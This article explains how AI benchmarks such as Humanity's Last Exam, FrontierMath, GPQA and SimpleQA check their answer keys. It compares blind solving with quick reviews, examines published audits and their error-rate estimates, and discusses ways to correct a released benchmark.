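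Blind solving is demanding mainly because the reviewer has to be able to answer the question. Following a long proof takes far less time than finding one, and specialists typically need hours or days to solve a FrontierMath problem. If the answer comes from an unpublished experiment, a blind solver may have no way to reach it. Solvers also make mistakes, so someone has to work out which mismatches with the official answer come from the wording, and on a hard exam many do not. Reviewers still have to read the question and its rationale for other checks, such as whether the rationale cites a real source.

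### HLE's two rounds of reading

HLE's human reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. Before starting, they had to view at least ten examples that the organisers had already reviewed. Phan and colleagues compare the first round to academic peer review. Each question received one to three reviews, and its author could revise it after seeing the comments.

For the second round, the organisers picked people whose first-round reviews had been especially thorough. These reviewers graded each question again with the earlier comments in front of them, and the organisers approved questions on the basis of their feedback. The two rounds used different scales:

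| Score | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discard | Discard |
| 1 | Needs major revision, or too easy | Needs major revision, or reviewer unsure |
| 2 | Needs some revision, borderline difficulty | Needs minor revision |
| 3 | Okay: challenging, but below graduate level | Easy question that models got wrong |
| 4 | Great: graduate level or challenging enough | Borderline: uninteresting, or a model got it right |
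| 5 | Top-notch | Okay to include |
| 6 | (not used) | Top question in its category |

First-round reviewers could also choose "Unsure" if they doubted the answer or found the submitter suspicious.

Both scales mostly rate how hard or interesting a question is, and neither has a score for ambiguity. The instructions required a precise question with one correct answer, so a reviewer could mark down an ambiguous question, but the score would not show why. A hard, interesting question with a small gap in its wording could reasonably have received a 2 or a 4. Reviewers could have answered a separate yes-or-no question about ambiguity in a few seconds.

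The organisers estimated that reviews took three to five minutes on average. They asked reviewers to check that the answer was a plausible response, but did not require them to solve the question if they lacked the background or would need more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues apply the same five-minute limit to checking the rationale. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* omits the limit and states only that reviewers were not expected to verify a rationale's full accuracy.

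In five minutes, a reviewer can see that a question asks for an opinion or lacks a unit, but can rarely find a missing assumption in research-level category theory, where just understanding the question may take longer. A reviewer who followed the instructions could therefore approve a question with a wrong answer key. Many must have done so, because the estimated rate of expert disagreement was 15.4% in later audits where people solved sampled questions in full.

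The organisers had practical reasons for the limit. Reviewing each of the 13,000 questions that passed the difficulty filter one to three times, at three to five minutes per review, takes between 650 and 3,250 hours. If one expert had spent half an hour solving each question, the work would have taken 6,500 hours. At GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, it would have cost about $650,000, more than HLE's prize pool.

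But the organisers could have used blind solving only on the questions they were about to publish. At half an hour each, 2,500 questions would have taken 1,250 hours and cost about $125,000, a quarter of the prize pool. Some questions need more than half an hour, and in a few subjects a second expert may be nearly impossible to find. Even so, blind solving would probably have been a better use of the money than some of the prizes.

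### FrontierMath's peer review

Besiroglu and colleagues report that expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and looked for shortcuts that would let a model find the answer without doing the mathematics. In a second review of a random sample, about 1 in 20 problems had errors that needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues compare this to the error rate in ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled images. They do not say how long a review took or whether reviewers tried a problem before seeing its solution.

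That estimate was far too low. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) puts the original estimate at 7%, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong answer keys and faults in the scripts that check answers. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but used 10% as a cautious figure. In May 2026, it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. The corrected version a month later addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

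The errors were at least as common in the easier problems as in the hardest ones. Based on the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the easier tiers (43%).

Some of the 42% may be slips that the 2024 reviewers would not have counted, but fatal errors in a third of the problems would still be about five times the higher of the two original estimates. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the second reviewers worked in much the same way as the first. If both followed the author's argument, both could accept the same unstated assumption, and the second review would find only errors the first had missed through carelessness. An error rate from a second review is therefore best treated as a minimum.

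### Blind answers in GPQA and SimpleQA

GPQA's makers put each question through four steps:

1. The author wrote the question, four options and an explanation of the answer.
2. An expert in the same field answered it without seeing the key, then gave feedback.
3. The author revised the question.
4. Another expert answered the revised version, again without seeing the key.

Non-experts then tried the question, as part of testing whether it could be answered by searching. Putting the second expert check after the revision is sensible, because a revision can introduce new mistakes and the expert in step 4 reads the new wording fresh. HLE's second-round reviewers, by contrast, had already read the earlier comments, so they knew what the author meant.

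The experts' score rises from 65% to 74% after adjusting for mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Those mistakes account for about a quarter of their mismatches with the key (9 of 35 percentage points). The remaining 26 points must be a mixture of questions that were too hard for the expert, disputes that the explanation did not settle, and questions with real faults. The published figures do not separate these, so the 26% cannot be used as an estimate of how many keys are wrong.

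The 65% is also stronger evidence than the 74%, because an expert who has just read a confidently written explanation may accept it too readily, especially on a topic slightly outside their own research.

Giving experts four options weakens the check for ambiguity. An expert whose reading leads to an unlisted answer will usually reread the question and find the reading the author intended. This does little harm while models see the same options, but it becomes a problem when models have to answer without them. Chandak and colleagues needed questions that were clear without options, and could use only 126 of the Diamond questions.

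GPQA Diamond keeps a question only if both experts answer it correctly and most non-experts do not. This rule protects well against wrong answer keys but discards many sound questions. If experts are right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on only 42% of questions, even if every key is correct. The rule also favours questions that specialists find manageable.

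SimpleQA's questions are much easier to check because anyone with a web browser can look up the answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how OpenAI had "AI trainers", people it hired to produce data for its models, write 4,326 questions and check each other's work. ChatGPT first screened the drafts for problems such as a missing unit and sent faulty ones back to their authors. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. The question stayed only if all of the following were true:

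- The two answers matched, according to ChatGPT.
- The second trainer agreed that there was a single, indisputable answer.
- The second trainer agreed that the answer would not change over time.
- The trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

OpenAI's team dropped questions that failed this check, while GPQA's team repaired them. Dropping makes sense for short factual questions, which are quick to replace, but it would waste a question that took a physicist a week to write.

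As a final test, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the surviving questions and matched the agreed answer on 94.4% of them. Wei and colleagues went through the 56 mismatches by hand:

| Cause of the mismatch | Questions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT marked a correct answer wrong | 15 |
| The trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The trainer's answer contradicted the trainer's own source | 6 |
| The question or its key had a real fault | 28 |

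Only half of the mismatches came from faulty questions. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, but it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. Reputable websites also gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

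OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) puts the set's "inherent error rate" at approximately 3%. The estimate comes from a sample of 1,000 questions, so its margin of error is about one percentage point either way. The 28 flawed questions in the sample had all passed a blind check, so they help measure how many errors get through when one matching answer is enough to pass. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the third trainer could have repeated a mistake that the first two had made. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so an error there could easily have misled all three. Requiring two websites as sources helps, although many websites copy from Wikipedia.

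### What agreement between two solvers proves

How much agreement proves depends on whether solvers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that two experts each get 20% of questions wrong and that the mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. On a short-answer question, two wrong answers will usually differ. If one pair in ten happens to be the same, the experts agree on a wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is then

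0.4 ÷ (64 + 0.4) ≈ 0.6%

With four multiple-choice options, two wrong answers match by chance a third of the time, and the share rises to 2%, which is still low.

Now suppose that on 10% of questions both experts hold the same misconception and give the same wrong answer. To keep each expert's overall error rate at 20%, let them err independently on one in nine of the other questions. They agree on the right answer for

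90% × (8/9)² ≈ 71%

of all questions, and on a wrong one for

10% + 90% × (1/9)² × 1/10 ≈ 10%

| | Independent mistakes | Shared misconception on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert's error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Agree on the right answer | 64% | 71% |
| Agree on a wrong answer | 0.4% | 10% |
| Total agreement | 64% | 81% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 12% |

The experts are equally good in both cases, but when they share a misconception, about 20 times as many of the agreed answers are wrong. Total agreement also rises from 64% to 81%, so an organiser who judged the review by its agreement rate would prefer the worse result.

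Shared misconceptions are fairly common. Two Hebrew scholars who learned from the same older grammar could produce the same outdated list of closed syllables for HLE's sample question. Two chemists from one laboratory may share an assumption that nobody outside it would make. It therefore helps to choose a solver who trained elsewhere or would naturally use another method. In mathematics, checking the answer numerically by computer is often better than having a second mathematician follow the same line of proof.

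The answer key is the author's own answer, so the author counts as one of the two solvers. One blind solver who matches the key is therefore enough for the kind of agreement in this example, and a second blind solver from the same department may add very little.

### Sorting a disagreement

When a solver's answer differs from the key, someone should first compare the two by hand, because they may differ only in how they are written, as in 15 of SimpleQA's 56 mismatches. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in a test on Indian financial regulation. A second person answered 180 questions without seeing the reference answers, and a program compared the two sets of answers. They agreed on only 81.8% of the numerical questions, with eight mismatches. The reference answers were often bare numbers, while the second person tended to write out the whole calculation,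 and the program's strict rules could miss the same number inside a longer answer.

If the answers really differ, the author and the solver should each write out their reasoning so that a third person can find where they first disagree. That person then rereads the question without the author's rationale and checks whether the wording rules out either answer. If only the rationale rules out the solver's answer, the question is ambiguous, even if the intended meaning seems obvious once explained.

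The iodine question can produce all three results. In the finished version, someone who counts 12 days from when the patient swallows the capsule, instead of 14 from the time on the label, gets

400 × 2^(−12 ÷ 8.02) ≈ 142

when the right answer is 119.

| Diagnosis | Iodine example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Solver mistake | The key is 119 and the solver answers 142 | Keep the question, and record the mistake in case others repeat it |
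| Key error | The key is 142 and the solver answers 119 | Correct the key and rationale, then rerun the difficulty filter |
| Ambiguity | On the original draft, the key is 119 and the solver answers 106 | Reword the question, or drop it if no wording works |

A question with a corrected answer key has to go through the difficulty filter again, because the models' original answers may have been right. After any change to the key or the wording, a new person should solve the question blind, since the first solver now knows what the author meant. If several solvers make the same mistake, that is a reason to recheck the wording, even if the question is technically clear.

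If the two sides still disagree, a third expert can solve the question blind. If that doesn't settle the dispute, the organisers should drop the question. The author shouldn't make the decision, because they may stand to lose a prize or a place on the paper. If the dispute comes from conflicting sources, as with Nixon's retirement date, the author can sometimes fix the question by naming the source to use. But the question is then about what that source states, and it may no longer be worth asking.

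### The four designs compared

| | Reviewers | Blind? | Time per question | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | One to three people with graduate degrees, then selected reviewers and organisers | No | 3–5 minutes per review | None for the reviews themselves |
| GPQA | Two experts, with a revision in between | Yes | About 15 minutes per expert | 65%, or 74% after discounting recognised mistakes |
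| FrontierMath | Expert mathematicians, with a second review of a sample | Not stated | Not stated | Second review found errors in about 1 in 20 |
| SimpleQA | A second trainer, plus a third for 1,000 questions | Yes | Not stated | 94.4% for the third trainer |

The percentages in the last column are not a ranking of the four benchmarks by quality. SimpleQA's 94.4% is for questions that had already passed one blind check and whose answers people could look up. GPQA's 65% is for difficult science questions, which good experts often get wrong. FrontierMath's figure looks almost as good as SimpleQA's, but it comes from a different kind of check, and later corrections showed that it was a poor measure of quality.

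For a new benchmark of HLE's size, a quick reading is still a good way to reject spam, opinions and badly formatted questions. Each remaining question needs at least one blind answer from someone who did not learn the subject from its author. If there isn't enough money for that, publishing fewer questions would be better than skipping the check. At a score of 50%, cutting a benchmark from 2,500 questions to 1,000 raises the margin of error from two points to about three, a small loss compared with an error rate of 15%.

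## Estimating how many answers are wrong after release

HLE's organisers published the answer keys and rationales with the 2,500 public questions, so outsiders could check them. FutureHouse's July 2025 figure of 29% for chemistry and biology and the organisers' 15.4% for the whole public set don't measure the same error rate, because the auditors counted different things.

### FutureHouse's audit

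FutureHouse noticed errors in HLE while testing its literature-search agent on the benchmark. Michael Skarlinski and three colleagues then worked with subject experts to check the text-only biology and chemistry questions, reportedly 321 of them. The experts judged each answer key with its rationale in front of them instead of answering the question blind. FutureHouse's own AI tools helped search for evidence. An answer counted as wrong if peer-reviewed research directly contradicted it.

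A search agent suits this definition of an error because it can look through far more papers than a reviewer can in an hour. But it can also miss an obscure paper or misread one, so the human check matters.

In its headline, FutureHouse called about 30% of the answers "likely wrong", and The Decoder described them as incorrect or misleading. Both descriptions go a little further than the finding, which was that the answers conflict with published research, because that research can be out of date or mistaken. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that people and AI tools had both validated. FutureHouse builds literature-search agents, so it benefits from an exam whose answers match the literature, and HLE's organisers benefit from a low error rate.

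### The margin of error

FutureHouse gave its result as 29 ± 3.7%, and called this a 95% confidence interval. The usual formula for a sample of 321 questions gives a wider one:

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 321) ≈ 5.0 points

A margin of 3.7 points would require a sample of about 580 questions, but the subset contains only 321. If the experts judged all 321, a statement about those questions has no sampling error, and the only uncertainty is whether the experts judged them correctly.

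The figure of 3.7 does match the standard error for a sample of 150:

√(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 150) ≈ 3.7 points

The 3.7 in "29 ± 3.7%" may be a standard error, which is only about half of a 95% margin and is often confused with one. This is a guess from the arithmetic. If the experts reviewed a random 150 of the questions, the 95% margin would be 7.3 points, or about 5.3 after allowing for their having checked nearly half of the subset. In any case, "between a quarter and a third" is a safer summary of the result.

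### The ampule question

One of the disputed questions asks for the "BUD" of a single-dose ampule, counted from when it is punctured in a sterile environment. BUD stands for beyond-use date, the point after which a pharmacist must no longer use a preparation. An ampule is a small sealed glass container that is opened by snapping its neck.

The answer in the key is one hour. The rationale cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing sterile drugs. According to the rationale, using an ampule immediately is best practice, but the standard allows an hour from puncture or opening.

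FutureHouse could not find this in the chapter. It read the one-hour limit as applying to single-dose vials, which have a stopper a needle can pierce, and concluded that an ampule should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a likely source of the mistake in a slide from a 2019 meeting of California's pharmacy board, which is easy to misread as allowing an hour for ampules.

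According to FutureHouse, AI research tools often reach the answer "one hour" by making the same mistake as the question's author. A model's agreement with the answer key is therefore weak evidence that the key is right, since the model can repeat the author's mistake.

This looks like a real error in the answer key, because the rationale relies on a public document. The wording is also a problem, because "puncture" fits a vial better than an ampule and the question names neither the standard nor its edition.

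Another of FutureHouse's examples is less convincing. The question is which of several foods adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, and the answer key says nectar. The rationale refers to several papers recording this, but FutureHouse could not find them. It found reports of related insects feeding on nectar, and a study of stomach contents that found aphids and occasionally pollen. These findings don't rule out a record of a snakefly drinking nectar, and the question's author could settle the matter by naming one paper.

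The same rationale includes the claim that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. This seems to be false, because people introduced snakeflies there around 1900, although they did not become established. The answer key could still be right, so auditors need to record a faulty rationale separately from a faulty key.

### What the organisers found

Phan and colleagues describe two rounds of auditing, each covering 200 questions. Students from leading American universities solved the sampled questions in full. When a student disagreed with an answer key, the organisers relayed comments between the student and the question's author until they agreed.

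The first round was partly a search for common signs of trouble, which included open-ended formats, rounded values, and question writers whose submissions reviewers had often rejected. The organisers removed or revised other questions with the same problems and then drew a new sample of 200. The final estimate of the expert disagreement rate was 15.4%. This rate is the share of audited questions on which reviewers reject the answer key under a stated procedure.

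The sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.154 × 0.846 ÷ 200) ≈ 5.0 points

which puts the rate between about 10% and 20%. Across the public set, that is anywhere from 260 to 510 questions. (No whole number of questions out of 200 comes to exactly 15.4%, but 30 out of 195 does, so the organisers may have left a few out.)

After FutureHouse published its result, the organisers separately reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question on which at least one reviewer dissented.

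The 18% and 25% figures come from the same review, so sampling doesn't explain the difference between them. The organisers consider the single-dissent rule close to FutureHouse's method, and 25% is compatible with FutureHouse's 29% if its margin of error is at least five points. The two sides therefore seem to agree fairly well on how often an expert will object to an answer in these subjects, but they disagree on how many of those objections are justified.

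### How the counting rule changes the rate

| Rate | Questions | What counts against a question |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicts the key |
| 25% | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer rejects the key |
| 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | The objection survives further review and the author's reply |
| 15.4% | Sample of the whole public set | The objection survives discussion with the author and organisers |

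None of these estimates is exactly the share of official answers that are wrong. Checking answers against the literature misses errors it doesn't cover, such as a slip in arithmetic, and can mark a correct answer as wrong when the literature is out of date. Counting every reviewer disagreement as a wrong answer includes the reviewers' own mistakes.

Waiting for the author's reply removes many of those mistakes, but an author may win the argument by explaining what the question was supposed to mean, which leaves the question just as ambiguous for a model taking the exam. An author can also defend a wrong answer persuasively, especially to a student who knows less about the subject.

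The number of reviewers matters too. Suppose that 15% of questions have real flaws, that each reviewer rejects 80% of the flawed questions and 5% of the sound ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Questions flagged | Flagged questions with real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who objects | 16% | 74% |
| Three reviewers, any one objects | 27% | 55% |
| Three reviewers, at least two object | 14% | 96% |

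The same exam could thus have a reported error rate of 14% or 27%. The organisers are right that one objection is not enough to count a question as flawed when several people have reviewed it. Still, the 27% of questions that drew at least one objection include nearly all of the flawed ones, so they are good candidates to check next.

### The dispute over unpublished evidence

The organisers' main defence is that some HLE answers rest on contributors' unpublished research, so an auditor who checks only published papers may mark a correct answer wrong. Phan and colleagues also argue that when a question asks for the most plausible option, a reviewer may reject the best one listed because it is imperfect.

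Both points are fair, but they probably explain only a small part of the 29%. An unpublished experiment will usually have no literature about it, and FutureHouse counted only direct conflicts. The defence works when an author's experience contradicts published work, and the author should then be able to produce a notebook or some data. It does not help with the ampule question, which depends on a published standard, or with the oganesson question.

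The organisers also point out that physicians often disagree about complex health questions, and that other expert-level benchmarks have similar disagreement rates. This is a reasonable explanation for the 18% of questions in dispute, but a poor reason to keep them, because HLE's rules require an answer that other experts in the field would accept. A question breaks that rule if good physicians regularly give different answers, even if its author's answer is right.

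FutureHouse has the stronger case on individual questions, but the organisers' way of calculating the error rate is easier to defend. Probably around 20% to 25% of the chemistry and biology questions have a wrong answer key or a serious ambiguity, which is bad for an exam on which leading models' scores now differ by a few points.

### HLE's physics questions

A newer audit found a higher rate in another subject. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, started with the 202 HLE physics questions that have no image. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each, with tools on the fifth, and sent the 98 questions it never got right to physics PhD students for review. The reviewers put each failure into one of three categories:

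| Cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question or its answer key was defective | 86 |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 4 |
| The model was wrong | 8 |

So 86 of the 202 questions, or 43%, were defective by this count. The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 104 questions the model got right, and some of those may have wrong answer keys that the model happened to match.

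One of the 86 is a plain mistake in arithmetic. It concerns the angles between four stars as two observers in relative motion see them, and asks for the value of

(1 − cos θ₁₄) ÷ (1 − cos θ₃₄)

The answer key lists −√2, but the correct value is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A cosine is never greater than 1, so this fraction's numerator and denominator can't be negative, which rules out a negative answer. The question writer had the right formula but made a mistake at the end. A reviewer could have caught the error within HLE's five-minute limit without solving the problem.

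Most defects are probably harder to judge. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24. In each disagreement, one reviewer blamed the question or answer key, the other blamed the grader or the model, and a third reviewer then decided. Even if all 24 had been ruled not defective, at least 62 questions would still have been labeled defective, which is 31% of the 202.

The reviewers saw the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have biased them towards the model's answer. Ansari and colleagues also counted a missing assumption as a defect if the intended answer depended on it, and they did not give the question writers a chance to reply. An audit that used blind solvers and let the question writers reply would probably find fewer defects.

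The 43% and the organisers' 15.4% could both be correct, but it is more likely that the students who audited HLE missed many flaws that are easier to see with a strong model's solution at hand. Physics makes up only 9% of HLE, so if 43% of the physics questions are defective, a rate of about 13% in the other subjects would still give 15.4% overall. A random sample of 200 questions would include only about 18 from physics, far too few to measure its error rate. HLE-Verified, a revised edition of the exam, has since checked the questions more systematically.

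More carefully built physics benchmarks had similar problems. Ansari and colleagues found defects in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they reviewed (38%). They had no access to the official solutions, so specialists solved the challenges themselves. In one, the problem statement did not specify which of two common conventions for spin to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. In a separate audit, Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements. Experts found defects in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar materials.

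### FrontierMath

The 2026 review of FrontierMath that found errors in 42% of its problems began with AI assistance, and Epoch AI followed it with a human review. Most of the faulty problems were repairable:

| | Corrected | Removed | Problems before the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 300 |
| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 50 |

Epoch AI removed 4% of the faulty problems in the easier tiers but 37% of those in Tier 4. This may be because a flaw in a research-level problem is more likely to undermine the whole problem, but seven removals are too few to be sure.

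This review covered every problem, so its 42% figure has no sampling error and is a useful check on Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 1 in 20. Chance in drawing Epoch AI's sample cannot explain the difference. If 42% of the problems have errors, the probability of finding at most one in a random sample of 20 is about 3 in 10,000, and the probability of finding a rate as low as 1 in 20 in a larger sample is even smaller.

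A confidence interval on an audit accounts only for sampling error. HLE's five-point margin is valid only if the students recognised every flaw they came across, and nobody has tested whether they did.

### GPQA Diamond

Estimates of the share of GPQA Diamond questions that are flawed range from about 8% to at least 26%. LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmarks, cites Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the questions (about 16 of 198) may be invalid. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises an unnamed researcher's audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, in which up to 12% of questions had formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several valid answers. *Humanity's Last Hallucination*, a self-published audit, claims that at least 26% of GPQA Diamond and at least 33% of HLE overall are defective.

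The scores of current models provide a rough check on these figures. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, so its answers differ from the key on only about seven questions. If 26% of the questions (51) were defective, its answers would have to match the key on at least 44 of those. A model that reasoned correctly would rarely match a wrong key, so most of the 26% must be either false alarms or questions whose flaws leave the intended answer recognisable.

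Even the 8% estimate is hard to reconcile with that score if every invalid question has a wrong key. GPT-6 Astra would have to match at least nine of the 16 wrong keys, but guessing among four options would match about four. The score also exceeds the 92% to 93% ceiling that 0dev attributes to faulty questions.

GPQA has been public since 2023, so models may have memorised some of its wrong keys. If they have not, at most about 4% of GPQA Diamond's keys are wrong, not counting any on which the model made the same mistake as the question's author. That would be a much lower error rate than HLE's, and it fits the strict rule used to select the Diamond questions.

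### An audit that would settle the dispute

The organisers and FutureHouse could settle their disagreement about chemistry and biology with one joint audit:

1. **Cover all 321 questions.** This removes the sampling error. An audit of the whole exam could use a random sample instead, but would need about 680 questions for a margin of three points if the error rate is near 20%.
2. **Define the categories first.** Each question should end up as sound, ambiguous, wrong in its key, or impossible to verify. Reviewers should record faults in the rationale separately.
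3. **Have two outside experts answer each question blind,** without any model's response to guide them. Where a full solution would take too long, they can at least outline their approach first, as Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers of CritPt to do.
4. **Let the author reply with evidence.** A page reference or experimental data would count. An explanation of what the question meant would not, unless the wording already supports it.
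5. **Give the final decision to a third expert** whom both sides accept and who works for neither.
6. **Test the reviewers.** The organisers can mix in some questions whose keys they have deliberately changed, and others whose answers are beyond doubt.
7. **Publish every judgment,** including those from before the author's reply, so that readers can apply their own counting rule.

Step 6 makes it possible to correct for the reviewers' mistakes:

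true rate = (share rejected − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If reviewers reject 16% of the exam's questions, and in testing they reject 80% of altered keys and 5% of sound ones, the estimated share of wrong answers in the exam is (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 15%. Altered keys may be easier to spot than natural mistakes, in which case the true share is higher.

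Paying two experts to spend an hour each on 321 questions would cost about $64,000 at GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, not counting the third expert's pay. HLE's prize pool was nearly eight times as large.

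## Correcting a released benchmark

When an audit casts doubt on a question, the organisers can keep it, repair it, remove it or label it uncertain. Every option except keeping it makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

Suppose that a model answers 1,300 of 2,500 questions correctly, and that an audit then casts doubt on 100 of them, five of which the model got right. Suppose also that it would get 60 of the 100 right after repairs. The same model then has these scores:

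| Option | Score | Comparison with older scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 52.0% | Unaffected |
| Remove | 54.0% | Possible if testers saved each model's result on every question |
| Repair | 54.2% | Testers must regrade old responses or run the old models again |
| Label uncertain | 52.0% on everything, 54.0% without the uncertain questions | Possible for both figures, with saved results |

A wrong answer in the key is much easier to fix than a badly worded question, because a tester can regrade saved responses in minutes. After a question is reworded, every model has to answer it again, and some scores can never be updated because companies withdraw old models. Removing faulty questions is simpler, but it changes the mix of subjects when errors are more common in some fields than in others.

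### HLE's own revisions

HLE had 3,000 questions when Phan and colleagues first described it in January 2025. An archived Scale Labs leaderboard covers a 2,700-question version, and the organisers settled on 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025.

Part of the last reduction came from a bug bounty, which invited the public to report errors and closed on 21 March 2025. The organisers removed all the correctly reported errors, as well as the questions that their search check had found too easy to look up. According to Scale Labs, they replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool, so they must have removed more than 200.

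These removals hardly changed the very low scores of early 2025, but corrections matter much more now. Removing 200 questions from a set of 2,700 raises a model's score from 55% to 59.4% if it had got all 200 wrong.

The organisers did not change the 2,500 questions after that, even though later audits put the share of disputed answers at 15% or more. Instead, the Center for AI Safety maintains a separate version, HLE-Rolling, which it has corrected over the past year using internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The latest release is dated 17 September 2026. Researchers can keep using the original to compare against older models and move to HLE-Rolling once faulty questions are the only thing keeping scores down.

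Keeping both versions is a sensible arrangement, but the organisers also replaced some easy questions in HLE-Rolling with harder ones from the held-out set. This has three drawbacks:

- Corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions lower them, so a model's total could stay the same while both effects were large.
- The questions that models answer easily are mostly ones with correct keys. Replacing them with questions that few models have solved could bring in new errors.
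- A question that moves from the private set to the public one can no longer help to show whether models have memorised the public questions.

Organisers can test the same models on both versions of a benchmark to estimate how much of a change in scores comes from the revised questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this when it revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and hallucination. Models scored two points lower on average on the new version, with a median difference of 0.6 points.

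### How HLE-Verified checked the exam

The most thorough published correction of HLE comes from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (February 2026) reports on all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues judged the problem, answer and rationale separately, since a faulty rationale alone doesn't affect a model's score.

The first stage decided which questions were usable as they stood:

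1. Outside specialists judged each of the three parts valid or invalid and added brief notes.
2. Several leading models attempted the question, with eight attempts allowed, and a program compared their final answers with the key.
3. Alibaba's own experts weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted a question only if the problem and the answer were both sound and they saw no serious risk of ambiguity.

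The second stage repaired questions whose faults seemed fixable. Two independent teams of experts each proposed corrections to the problem, then the solution, then the answer. Models could also be used to generate further repairs. Alibaba's experts then chose or combined the proposals, changing as little as possible and preserving what each question was meant to test.

| Result | Questions | Share |
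|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

A question needed positive evidence to count as verified, and many of the revised questions had faults only in the rationale. These figures therefore do not mean that almost three-quarters of HLE is wrong.

The share with a changed problem or answer can be worked out from the models' scores. If nothing else changed, a model's gain on the whole exam should equal its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the exam. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points overall and 29.94 on the changed questions:

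7.78 ÷ 29.94 ≈ 26%

The figure is almost exactly the same for four other models. The scores cover only HLE's roughly 2,150 text questions, so Alibaba changed the problem or answer in about 560 of them. Some changes only tidied up notation.

The uncertain questions come disproportionately from certain fields. The repair stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle whether an answer is right. Doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities mostly went into the uncertain group. Each uncertain question is labelled with the source of doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, which is more useful than deleting it. The other 1,811 questions make a more reliable exam but cover a narrower range of subjects.

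### What was wrong with the questions

Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 types: five in the problem, ten in the rationale and four in the answer. This table shows the most common problem fault in each field, and the share of answer faults that were wrong answers rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted ones.

| Field | Most common fault in the problem | Answer faults that were wrong answers |
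|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Notation or terminology (40%) | 89% |
| Physics | Ambiguous or contradictory wording (57%) | 80% |
| Chemistry | Notation or terminology (57%) | 71% |
| Biology and medicine | Factual error (33%) | 97% |
| Computer science | Notation or terminology (95%) | 78% |

Each percentage is a share of the faults in that part of the question, not a share of all questions. Outside the verified group, most problem statements were valid, but only about half of the answers were, and more rationales were invalid than valid. Reviewers who mainly read the problem statement would therefore miss most of the faults.

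Some of the repairs are easy to confirm. One chemistry question gave contradictory molecular masses, so it had no correct answer. A mathematics question had a formula that failed for small values of n, and the corrected formula, n(n + 1) ÷ 2, follows from a short standard calculation. A medical question placed the cause of complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, in the wrong part of the brainstem.

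A repaired computer science question is more debatable. It is about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next piece of text, called a token, and the target model checks the proposal. The target accepts a token with this probability:

min(1, target probability ÷ draft probability)

The question asks for the expected acceptance rate in a sanity check where the same model is both the draft and the target. Its author answered that the rate should be less than 1. Drafting and checking use slightly different calculations on a graphics chip, so rounding can give the same token two different probabilities. If the draft gives a token a probability of 0.501 and the target gives it 0.500, the target accepts it only 99.8% of the time.

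Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal in theory. They classified the original as a wrong answer that confused theory with hardware. But people run sanity checks on real hardware, and an engineer could easily defend "less than 1". The question's wording seems as much at fault as the answer key, and adding "assuming exact arithmetic" would have removed the ambiguity.

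### Did the repairs favour the models?

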